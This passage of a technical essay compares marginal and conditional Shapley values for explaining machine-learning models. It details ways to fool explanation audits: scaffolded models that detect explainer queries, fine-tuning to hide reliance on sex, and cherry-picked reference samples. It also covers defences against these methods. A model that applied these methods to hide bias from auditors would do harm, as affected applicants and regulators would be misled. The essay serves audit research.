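LIME and Shapley values don't differentiate the model, so they don't directly depend on its off-manifold derivatives. But they run the model on altered inputs, many of them impossible, and the data don't determine its output for those either.

Census records used to predict income have one column for marital status and another for the person's role in the household. To measure how much marital status contributes to the score of a woman who has never married, a Shapley calculation keeps "never married" and may take the other features from someone else's record. If that record belongs to a married man, the model scores a person who is a husband but has never married. *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020), a blog post by the London AI company Faculty, shows that fixing age at 20 and taking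 driving experience from a random person can produce a 20-year-old with 21 years of driving experience. LIME has the same problem because its usual version for tables draws a new value for each feature separately.

### The two value functions

Let $\bar S$ be the features outside the subset $S$, and let $X$ be a randomly chosen real input. The marginal and conditional value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

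The only difference is the condition. Putting $v_{\text{marg}}$ or $v_{\text{cond}}$ in place of $v$ in the Shapley formula gives marginal or conditional Shapley values.

In the loan example, suppose half of the applicants are women and both sexes have an average income of 0.4. A woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 then gets these attributions:

| Model and value function | Gender | Income | Taxes |
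|---|---|---|---|
| Original, marginal | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Manipulated, marginal | −0.9 | 40.01 | −40 |
| Either model, conditional | −0.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Each row adds up to −0.89, the difference between her score and the average score. The bank's disguise works against marginal values, where gender's share of the manipulated attribution is about 1 percent, but not against conditional values, because they depend only on the model's outputs for real applicants.

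Conditional values also avoid two problems of tangent-space projection. The split between income and taxes doesn't depend on the units for taxes, because her tax payment determines her income in any currency. Gender keeps its full −0.9 although it has only two values, because the calculation compares realistic applicants and needs no derivative. However, taxes get half the credit for income, although the original model doesn't use them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that some researchers prefer marginal values for this reason.

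### A model that recognises the explainer

The bank needed an exact equation linking income and taxes. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a manipulator can do without one by training a classifier to recognise the explainer's queries. Their technique, which they call scaffolding, combines three parts. A detector $d(x)$ decides whether an input looks like real data. A biased rule $f(x)$ answers the real inputs, and a harmless rule $\psi(x)$ answers everything else:

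$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } d(x) = \text{real},\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The manipulator trains the detector to distinguish real records from copies altered in the same way as in LIME or SHAP (a widely used software package for Shapley values). The finished model applies the discriminatory rule to every real person whose record the detector classifies as real, but applies the harmless rule to most of the altered copies the explainer tests.

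Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets: COMPAS (records of criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (crime rates in US communities) and German Credit. The biased rules used only race, the racial make-up of a community or gender. The harmless rules used one or two features unrelated to these. The COMPAS experiment measured how often each feature ranked among the three most important, according to the captions reprinted in *SHLIME* (2025). Race ranked first when the biased rule was used alone, but LIME almost always ranked a harmless feature first when the scaffold was added. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP, especially when the harmless rule used two features. It worked better when the detector recognised the queries more accurately.

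The detector's accuracy affects which feature LIME ranks first. Suppose the detector catches a random share $q$ of the altered inputs. The average answer to a query is then $q\,\psi + (1-q)f$. LIME fits a linear model by weighted least squares, so its average coefficients mix those for $\psi$ and $f$ in the same proportions. If the two rules have equally strong effects, the harmless feature ranks first once $q$ exceeds one half, and at $q = 0.9$ its coefficient is nine times that of the sensitive feature. A real detector would probably need to be more accurate than this suggests, because it is most likely to miss queries close to the original record, and LIME gives these the most weight.

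Shapley values may fail to expose the bias, even though they have to add up to a difference between real predictions, which the biased rule determines. Suppose there are ten features, and the biased rule outputs 1 for the explained person and 0 for the reference person purely because of their race. The harmless rule outputs the value of an unrelated yes-or-no feature, and the two people differ in all the other features. If the detector recognises every mixture of the two records, the attributions are as follows.

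| Unrelated feature (explained person, reference person) | Race | Each of the 8 unused features | Unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Same value | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

Race alone determines the outcome for both people, but it gets exactly as much credit as the features that neither rule uses, so the attribution doesn't show that race matters. The total credit is still correct.

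### Conditioning as a remedy

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue that explanations should use the conditional value function because it gives the same explanation to any two models with the same outputs on the data distribution. The calculation uses no other outputs. The argument also applies to the scaffold, provided its detector makes no mistakes on real data.

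A company can also hide a model's use of a sensitive feature such as gender if the other features determine gender through some equation $x_1 = \tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_D)$. It can then replace gender in the model with $\tilde\Psi$. The new model makes the same decisions about real people but doesn't use the gender column, so the marginal Shapley value for gender is zero. The conditional Shapley value doesn't change.

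To demonstrate this on census data, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then fine-tuned it with the additional penalty

$$\alpha\,\big|f(x \text{ with sex} = 1) - f(x \text{ with sex} = 0)\big|,$$

which discourages it from responding when someone changes the sex entry alone. The tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people and had the same test accuracy of 85 percent. Its marginal value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. One could object that the tuned network really had stopped using the sex column. For Frye and colleagues, what matters is the information a feature carries, and a network can get much of the same information from entries such as "husband".

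Their outlier test has a more objective standard. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In 1 percent of the records, the first five features are instead readings of the opposite number. A standard outlier detector found these records without error. A correct explanation of why a record is an outlier should give the first five features the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, rising to about two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often at every noise level.

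This happens because the marginal calculation splices records together. Half of all normal records have a hidden number of 0 and half have 1, so a random reference record has the opposite number about half the time. Splicing two records with opposite numbers produces a new outlier, regardless of which features come from which record. The marginal calculation therefore measures the detector's response to outliers that the calculation itself created.

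Conditional values depend strongly on the data as well as on the model. If a classifier's output equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of the label, its conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y\mid x_S),$$

and the attributions tell us how informative each feature is about the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed Shapley values from the differences in accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single original forest. For a scientist studying drug use this agreement is welcome. An auditor, however, has to keep in mind that two features may get similar credit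 because they carry the same information, even if the model reads only one of them.

### Learning the conditional average

If the data consist of ten yes-or-no answers, we can estimate the conditional average by averaging over people who gave the same answers. But hardly any two records match when there are many features or continuous ones, so the average has to come from a model of the data. Frye and colleagues propose two methods for estimating it.

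The generative method learns to fill in missing features. It uses a variational autoencoder, with an encoder $q(z\mid x)$ that maps a complete record to latent numbers $z$, and a decoder $p(x\mid z)$ that maps them back. A second encoder $r(z\mid x_S)$ sees only the known features and learns to predict what the first encoder would have said. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

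where KL measures how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards agreement between the encoders. The third keeps the latent numbers close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, such as a bell curve. To explain a prediction, one samples latent numbers from $r$, decodes them and averages the classifier's outputs.

The supervised method never generates a record. It trains a surrogate model $g$ that sees only the known features and predicts the original model's output, by minimising

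$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big]$$

over random records and subsets. This works because the error splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\text{cond}}(S) - g(X_S))^2\big].$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains when some features are unknown, and no estimator can reduce it. The second is zero exactly when $g$ is the conditional average. The same error can therefore serve to compare any estimators of the conditional value function:

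| Dataset | Marginal splicing | Generative | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug data, direct averaging gives an error of 0.0436, which no estimator can remove. Subtracting it leaves about 0.020 for splicing, 0.010 for the generative method and 0.0005 for the supervised one. The supervised method also needed roughly a tenth as many runs of the original model, but it requires a new surrogate for each new model, whereas one generative model can serve every classifier trained on the same data.

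Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, point out problems with both. The generative method can change the known features along with the unknown ones, because it decodes a whole record from the latent numbers. Someone who asks about 30-year-olds may then get answers about 34-year-olds. The supervised method has a problem at the other extreme. A surrogate flexible enough to minimise its training error completely will learn the average over training records with exactly the same known values. If every value in a record is unique, knowing any one feature identifies the record, so $v(S) = f(x)$ for every non-empty $S$. Each feature then contributes only when it joins first, and all $D$ features get the same credit,

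$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\varnothing)}{D},$$

however the model works. Ordinary regularisation keeps a surrogate from memorising to this degree, and Frye and colleagues measured their errors on test data, where memorising would have hurt. The result does mean that a low training error is no evidence of a good surrogate.

### Other estimators and what they cost

Simpler estimators came first. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, to dependent features. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. One approach assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The unknown features then have the conditional mean

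$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S),$$

and a known covariance, so sampling them is easy. A copula method applies the same idea after transforming each feature separately to a normal distribution. An empirical method uses training records whose known features are similar to those of the explained input.

The best estimator depends on the data. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), methods that assumed the right distribution were the most accurate. For data with an unknown distribution, the study recommends a generative method or a regression model of the same type as the model being explained.

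Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, add TabPFN to this comparison. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a training table as part of its input and predicts without further training. This is useful for computing Shapley values, because $D$ features have $2^D$ subsets and the most accurate regression approach uses a separate model for each. On simulated normal data with eight features, TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, but the methods that assumed a normal distribution did better.

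On a version of the Abalone data with eight features, TabPFN reduced the error by 3.3 percent compared with the previous best method, a variational autoencoder. It took 4 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for the autoencoder, but the difference in time is somewhat inflated because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors. Using a single TabPFN for all feature subsets, with the unknown columns marked as missing, worked badly, probably because its artificial training tables rarely had entirely empty columns.

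Olsen and Christensen's results for the Wine data don't support their statement that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it isn't the best. The model being explained was a random forest, and separate random forests estimated its value function with an error of 0.071. The best version of TabPFN had an error of 0.129, not far below the 0.145 that comes from assuming independence. A random forest's output changes in steps, and TabPFN's smooth predictions apparently fit it poorly.

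Computation time is still a serious obstacle. The census data in this comparison have 14 features, which form 16,384 subsets. Explaining the predictions for 162 people took about three days with TabPFN and 35 days with a slightly more accurate alternative. Larger problems require sampling the subsets, which adds another source of error.

Many users therefore still get marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, use them by default. TreeSHAP's older setting isn't a substitute for conditioning, since Frye and colleagues found that its results on the drug data roughly followed the marginal ones. The package *shapr* (2025) implements many conditional estimators for R and Python, and includes the independence assumption only for reference. *Semiparametric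 Inference* adds that such packages don't provide confidence intervals with proven coverage for conditional importances, and derives them for importance averaged over a whole dataset. A user still can't easily tell whether a difference between two features in a single applicant's explanation is real or an estimation error.

### Models that agree on almost all data

Frye and colleagues' guarantee requires identical outputs on the data distribution, and Yeh and colleagues show that near-agreement isn't enough. They allow a manipulator to change the model's output at $x$ by a large amount if the probability density $p(x)$ is small, and prove that the conditional value function can then change by more than any fixed multiple of this allowance. This happens because a conditional average divides by the probability of the known features. Suppose a combination of known features occurs in one of 1,000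 records. Changing the output by 1 for half of the records with that combination affects only 0.05 percent of all records but changes $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ by 0.5.

They also tested this on census data. They added a dependence on sex to the income label, trained a network on it, and fine-tuned the network to reverse that dependence away from the data. The two networks made the same prediction for over 99 percent of test records. The importance of sex dropped from positive to negative under the marginal value function and fell by more than half under two conditional estimators.

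Both tests reveal more about the estimators than about conditioning itself. For the supervised method, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned the surrogate itself, keeping its validation error almost the same. A company can do this only if the auditor lets it supply the surrogate. For the sampling method, they drew 100 values at a time and weighted them by an estimated density. To keep the calculation stable, they limited the classifier behind that estimate to outputs between 0.01 and 0.99, so even an impossible record kept a small positive weight. If most of the 100 samples are unrealistic, these weights can add up. The experiment therefore shows that practical estimates of conditional values can be manipulated, which matters to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about exact values.

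Their own proposal multiplies the model's output by the density. With a fixed baseline record $x'$, the value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

so a spliced input counts for almost nothing if it is unrealistic. The importance of sex hardly changed under the manipulation. It was also cheaper to prepare on a subset of ImageNet, where training the density estimator took 74 seconds and training a surrogate took 2,976. However, these attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ rather than to a difference in predictions. A feature can get credit just for making the input more typical, which isn't what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. *ManifoldShap*, another method that restricts the queries to realistic inputs, belongs to the same debate about which properties a value function can combine.

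### Keeping LIME and SHAP but changing their samples

A less drastic defence keeps the explainer but replaces its crude alterations with realistic ones. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) takes its title from the Volkswagen scandal, in which car software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. The scaffold similarly hides the model's bias only when it detects an explainer's samples. In the defence, data generators learn the distribution of real records and produce the samples that LIME or SHAP sends to the model. If the detector classifies these samples as real, the model applies its biased rule and the explanation reveals the bias.

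The paper compares three kinds of generator, including a variational autoencoder, and none of them has the lowest error on every dataset. A manipulator who knows which generator the auditor uses can train a new detector on its output. The scaffold then works again to the extent that the generator's remaining mistakes let the detector distinguish its samples from real data. An explanation is conditional only if the generator fills in the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, so realistic samples alone don't make a marginal explanation conditional. *SHLIME* revisits Slack and colleagues' experiments and proposes a further defence of LIME and SHAP against the same attack.

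An auditor can also look for the attack directly. She records the model's answers to ordinary inputs. For each of the explainer's queries, she finds the most similar ordinary inputs and checks whether the model's answer is unusual compared with its answers to those. A scaffolded model uses one rule for real records and another for altered ones, so many of its answers to the queries will look unusual. She can then discard the suspicious queries and compute the explanation from the rest.

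Such a check can't establish intent to deceive, because a network built honestly may also behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. The check is easier to evade if the harmless rule gives plausible answers. For example, if a lending model approves 90 percent of applicants, a harmless rule that approves everyone would seldom give a suspicious answer.

### Choosing the reference data

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, change only the records that serve as references, whereas every manipulation described so far changes the model or the explainer. An auditor who checks the model's behaviour off the manifold would find no sign of the manipulation, because the model is unchanged.

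In their scenario, an auditor has found that a model gives women lower scores than men on average. The company replies that the difference comes from legitimate features. To check this, the auditor explains the predictions for women, with men as the reference group, and averages the Shapley values $\phi_i(x,z)$ over pairs of a woman $x$ and a man $z$. The averages add up to the difference in mean scores. If gender accounts for a large share of that difference, the model uses it directly. For privacy reasons, the company sends only a few hundred records from each group, and it chooses which ones.

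The company chooses the women at random. For each man $z_j$ in its files, it computes the average attribution to gender, $\Phi_s(z_j)$, that he would produce as a reference. It then looks for sampling weights $\omega_j$ that minimise

$$\Big|\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j)\Big| + \lambda\,\mathcal{W},$$

provided the sum keeps its original sign. Here $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the model's outputs to turn the true distribution for men into the weighted one. A large $\lambda$ keeps the sample inconspicuous, and a small one allows more manipulation. The problem has an efficient exact solution, and the company tries different values of $\lambda$ until the sample would pass a statistical test.

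This can only work if gender interacts with other features. In an additive model, every pair of a woman and a man gives gender the same credit, so no choice of men changes the average. But audits often explain probabilities, and on that scale even logistic regression has interactions. Suppose being a man adds 2 to the log-odds of approval, and all other features together add $u$. Compare a woman with $u=0$ to two different men:

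| Reference man | His probability of approval | Shapley value of gender |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 0$ | 0.881 | −0.381 |
| $u = 5$ | 0.999 | −0.193 |

The second man would almost certainly have got his loan even if he had been a woman, so using him as the reference halves gender's apparent effect. The company makes gender look less important by selecting more men like him, without inventing records or changing any prediction.

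Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with 200 records per group. The datasets were COMPAS, census income, a bank's marketing data and Communities and Crime. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90 percent on COMPAS and the marketing data and by about 50 percent on the other two, where the best attacks also reached 90 percent. Repeatedly drawing random samples and keeping the best one reduced the attribution less in the same time. An earlier genetic algorithm also reduced it less in that time, and it altered the reference records, often making them unrealistic enough for the auditor to notice.

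The auditor in these experiments had the model's outputs for everyone in both groups and compared them with the outputs for the records she received. Her tests consistently missed the fraud, partly because the company runs the same tests and rejects any weights that the tests would detect too often. Tests on the features rather than the outputs might have caught some of the attacks, but in this scenario the auditor doesn't have the full set of features to compare with.

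She could still limit the company's freedom by choosing the sample herself. She has the list of outputs, so she can pick 200 entries at random, ask for the records behind them, and run the model on each to check that the output matches. The company could then substitute only records that produce the listed output.

Laberge and colleagues' attack applies to marginal Shapley values, and they leave conditional Shapley values to future work. Conditioning may not prevent the attack, because the auditor also needs data to estimate the conditional averages. If the company supplies those data, it can influence which features seem to carry information about one another.

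## Why no method can both ignore unrealistic inputs and credit only the features a model uses

In the loan example, conditional Shapley values and tangent-space projection give taxes some credit, although the bank's original model doesn't use taxes. Marginal Shapley values give taxes no credit, but the bank can manipulate these values. A short argument shows that no attribution method can avoid both problems. The argument needs only two features that are equal in all real data, like the readings of two thermometers that always agree.

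1. Every realistic input has $x_1 = x_2$, so the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ have the same output on every realistic input.
2. A method that ignores unrealistic inputs gives the same attribution to any two models with the same output on every realistic input.
3. A method that credits only the features a model uses gives $x_2$ nothing when it explains $f$, and gives $x_1$ nothing when it explains $g$.
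4. When a model's output differs from its average, at least one feature gets some credit.

By 1 and 2, $f$ and $g$ have the same attribution. By 3, both of its entries must then be zero, which contradicts 4.

Premise 4 is weaker than completeness and only rules out a method that always returns zeros. None of the premises is specific to Shapley values, so the argument also covers gradients and path methods. It leaves a choice between premises 2 and 3.

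Giving up the symmetry axiom instead doesn't help. This Shapley axiom spreads credit equally over features that are equally informative about the prediction. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops it in order to use causal knowledge, for instance by adding causes before their effects. If $x_1$ is always added first, a conditional calculation gives it all the credit for $f$, but also all the credit for $g$, which doesn't use it.

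Real features are seldom exactly equal. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal variables with a correlation $\rho$ below 1, every pair of values can occur, so the strict contradiction disappears. The outputs of $f$ and $g$ then typically differ by about $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which is 0.45 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.045 when $\rho = 0.999$. However small this difference is, a method that credits only the features a model uses must still move all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$ when $g$ replaces $f$.

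### A worked case with correlation 0.9

Take $f(x) = x_1$, a correlation of 0.9 and the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The output is 1 and the average output is 0. The value functions differ in only one row:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Someone who learns that $x_2 = 1$ expects $x_1$ to be 0.9, and the conditional value function includes this inference. For two features, the Shapley formula is

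$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big],$$

and $\phi_1$ is the remainder. The marginal attribution is $(1, 0)$ and the conditional one is $(0.55, 0.45)$. For $g(x) = x_2$, the marginal attribution is $(0, 1)$ and the conditional one is $(0.45, 0.55)$, so conditional values hardly distinguish the two models.

The effect grows with the number of correlated features. If 100 features all equal 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, conditional values give 1.6 percent of the credit to the one feature the model uses and 1.0 percent to each of the 99 unused features.

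### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values with an argument about causes. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model, and only those numbers cause the output. Seeing that a person is tall changes what we expect them to weigh, but typing a larger height into a form doesn't change the weight entry. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them to the values in question and leave the others with their usual joint distribution. That gives the marginal value function,

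$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $do$ means setting the inputs rather than observing them. The equation requires no knowledge of how the real features influence one another.

The paper that introduced SHAP defined its value function with conditional expectations and approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues think the definition itself should have used marginal expectations. They wrote partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately, as Aas and colleagues had done.

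*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which nearly all the data are the pairs $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, with a very small share of $(5,5)$. The model is $f(x,y) = y^2$, which ignores $x$. For the rare pair, the output is 25, while the average output is about 2.5. Conditional Shapley values assign half of the difference, about 11.25, to $x$.

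This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never contributes gets nothing because, as both papers explain, the rule applies to the value function and not to the model. Learning $x = 5$ changes the conditional value because it identifies the record, so $x$ contributes in that game.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that a team could succeed in keeping a model from using a feature, then wrongly conclude from conditional values that the model still responds to it.

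Defenders of marginal values disagree about what to compare an input with. Suppose a model adds two independent features, both equal to 2, and this value is common for one feature and rare for the other. If the input is compared with an average over the data, the feature with the rare value gets more credit. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a failure of symmetry and propose comparing the input with a single baseline record instead. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the value farther from its mean contributes more to the unusual output.

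### The case for conditional values

Frye and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same fairness case. When the marginal value for sex fell to zero in their retrained census network, they counted this as a failure of marginal values, while Sundararajan and Najmi would presumably count it as a success. They agree on what each calculation returns but disagree on whether "depends on sex" refers to the model's formula or to the information in its decisions, so no experiment can settle the dispute.

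Frye and colleagues also doubt that marginal values reliably describe the formula, because a neural network's output on spliced records may be erratic. I think this objection is strong for neural networks and weak for the linear models in the examples above. Marginal values correctly describe the network as a function on all possible inputs, but training leaves much of that function undetermined.

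Frye and colleagues' other objection concerns importance averaged over a dataset. In an artificial example, the two features can represent disease severity and treatment intensity, and the outcome can represent death. Severe cases get more intensive treatment and die more often, but among severe cases, intensive treatment slightly lowers the death rate. A decision tree learned this pattern exactly. Averaged over all patients, the marginal value of treatment for the probability of the true outcome was negative. Frye and colleagues call this misleading because it suggests that knowing the treatment makes the model less accurate.

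The negative number is wrong as a share of the model's accuracy, but it does reflect how the model uses the treatment entry. Treatment lowers the predicted risk in severe cases, but most patients who receive intensive treatment are severe cases who often die, so the entry tends to push their predictions away from the outcome. This is useful to a doctor who wants to know how the entry affects the score. The conditional value, which was positive, is the better measure of how informative the entry is.

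### Causes among the features themselves

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses interventions too, but on the real features rather than the numbers entered into the model. Changing a real feature also changes whatever it causes. The result can match the marginal or the conditional values, depending on the causal structure.

Let $f(x) = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the expected $x_1$ to 0.9, and the attribution is $(0.55, 0.45)$, the same as the conditional one. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the attribution is $(1, 0)$. The correlation is the same in all three cases, so the user has to know the causal structure from another source.

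The impossibility argument still applies to this approach. When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_2$ gets credit for an indirect effect even though the model never uses $x_2$. So the paper's version of the rule about unused features gives zero credit only to a feature with neither a direct nor an indirect effect on the prediction.

### Features that cancel noise

A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues described the problem it causes in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The hum-only microphone from earlier is an example. One microphone records the word and the hum together, $x_1 = y + n$, and the other records only the hum, $x_2 = n$, where the loudness $y$ of the word and the loudness $n$ of the hum are independent standard normal variables. The model $f(x) = x_1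 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly.

| Word, hum | Inputs | Output | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) | (0.25, −0.25) |

The two value functions give the second microphone credit for different inputs. In the first row its reading is average, so the marginal calculation gives it no credit. The conditional calculation gives it a quarter of the credit, because a reading of zero means that everything in the other recording is speech. In the second row, someone who knows only $x_1 = 2$ would already guess that the word has a loudness of 1, so the conditional calculation gives the second reading no credit.

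Crediting the second microphone is correct, because without it the hum would return. But a scientist would be wrong to conclude that it picks up speech. To find which microphones pick up speech, Haufe and colleagues recommend converting a linear model's weights into a pattern based on each feature's covariance with the model's output. Here the covariance is 1 for the first microphone and 0 for the second. Every pair of readings in this example can occur, so restricting an explanation to the data manifold can't solve the problem.

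### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither value function is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Its two slogans are widely used, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

An auditor may have two questions about a model and gender, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Marginal values address whether the model uses the gender entry, provided nobody has manipulated the model. She needs conditional values to find out whether its decisions reflect information about gender from any source.

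A rejected applicant cannot learn what to change from either kind of Shapley value, because both compare her with other applicants and not with a changed version of herself. In the correlated example, she might decide to raise $x_2$ because its conditional credit is 0.45, but that would be useless unless $x_2$ causes $x_1$. She needs to know which of her features an action would change and what score the model would give the changed record.

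Conditional values are the natural choice for scientific discovery because, for an accurate model, they measure how informative the features are about the outcome. However, a feature that receives conditional credit may be a suppressor variable, which is informative only in combination with other features.

Sometimes a user needs to know how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. If the second thermometer breaks and starts to read three degrees too high, $f(x) = x_1$ is unaffected, but $g(x) = x_2$ is three degrees off, and no method that looked only at earlier data could have warned the user. Users face the same problem when an attacker can falsify one entry of a record but not the rest.

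Marginal values distinguish these two models, but for a neural network they average over random splices, which may look nothing like data from a drifting sensor or a forged record. An engineer concerned about a particular fault would learn more by simulating it.

### Weighting the output by the data density

Yeh and colleagues try to respect both the model and the data with their density-weighted value function, $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. They call the resulting attributions JBshap and derive the value function from axioms:

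- linearity in both the model and the density
- symmetry, if the model, the density, the input and the baseline all treat two features alike
- no effect for a feature that affects neither the model nor the density
- a starting value that depends only on the model and the density at the baseline
- a total equal to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$
- a $v(S)$ that depends only on inputs that share the known features
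- robustness to changes where the density is low

The uniqueness proof first uses the axioms about irrelevant features, the baseline and the known features to show that $v(S)$ can depend only on $f$ and $p$ at the single spliced input. Since $v(S)$ must also be linear in each, it must be a constant times their product, and the axiom about the total makes that constant 1.

Robustness follows immediately, though it isn't needed for this. If two models satisfy $|f_1 - f_2|\,p \le \varepsilon$ everywhere, their value functions also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Conditional values have no such bound. They are also nonlinear in the density, so the linearity axiom already excludes them, but someone who prefers conditional values has little reason to accept that axiom.

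The axiom about irrelevant features is also much weaker than a requirement to credit only the features the model uses. For $f(x) = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, with a correlation of 0.9 and a baseline of $(0,0)$, the density is 0.216 at the input and 0.026 at the splice $(1,0)$. The attribution is $(0.121, 0.095)$, so the unused feature $x_2$ gets 44 percent of the credit, almost as much as under conditional values. A model that always outputs 1 has an attribution of $(-0.075, -0.075)$, although it uses no features.

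Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, found a more extreme case. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables and let $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The product with the density is

$$f(x)\,p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2},$$

which doesn't contain $x_1$. All the credit goes to the unused feature and none to the one the model uses.

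Unusual inputs cause a further difficulty. Yeh and colleagues give an example with the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, three independent features and the input $(3, -3, 10)$. The third feature is irrelevant, so exact conditional values would give it no credit. In practice, a value of 10 is so rare that it almost identifies the record. Even with 100,000 records, a trained surrogate gave the third feature more credit than the other two received on average. Density weighting kept its credit low with only 10 records. But the density at this input is about $e^{-59}$ times its peak, so with a baseline at the origin, the density-weighted attributions add up to almost zero, while the model's output is 60.

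Yeh and colleagues deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of importance and measured the area under the curve as the values fell. Smaller areas are better.

| Value function | Area for output × density | Area for output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Density-weighted | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Single baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

Density weighting did best on the product it is designed to explain, but the simple baseline did best on the model's output. Another test measured the correlation between the summed attributions of random sets of pixels and the fall in the score when those pixels are removed. Density weighting had the highest correlation, at 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the baseline and 0.12 for the surrogate. To make the calculation feasible, Yeh and colleagues set $v(S)$ to zero whenever fewer than 80 percent of the pixels were known, since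 such images have very low density. The attributions therefore mainly reflect the effect of adding the last fifth of the pixels.

### Restricting the comparison to a region

Taufiq and colleagues leave the model's output as it is and limit where they evaluate it. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of acceptable inputs and the value function

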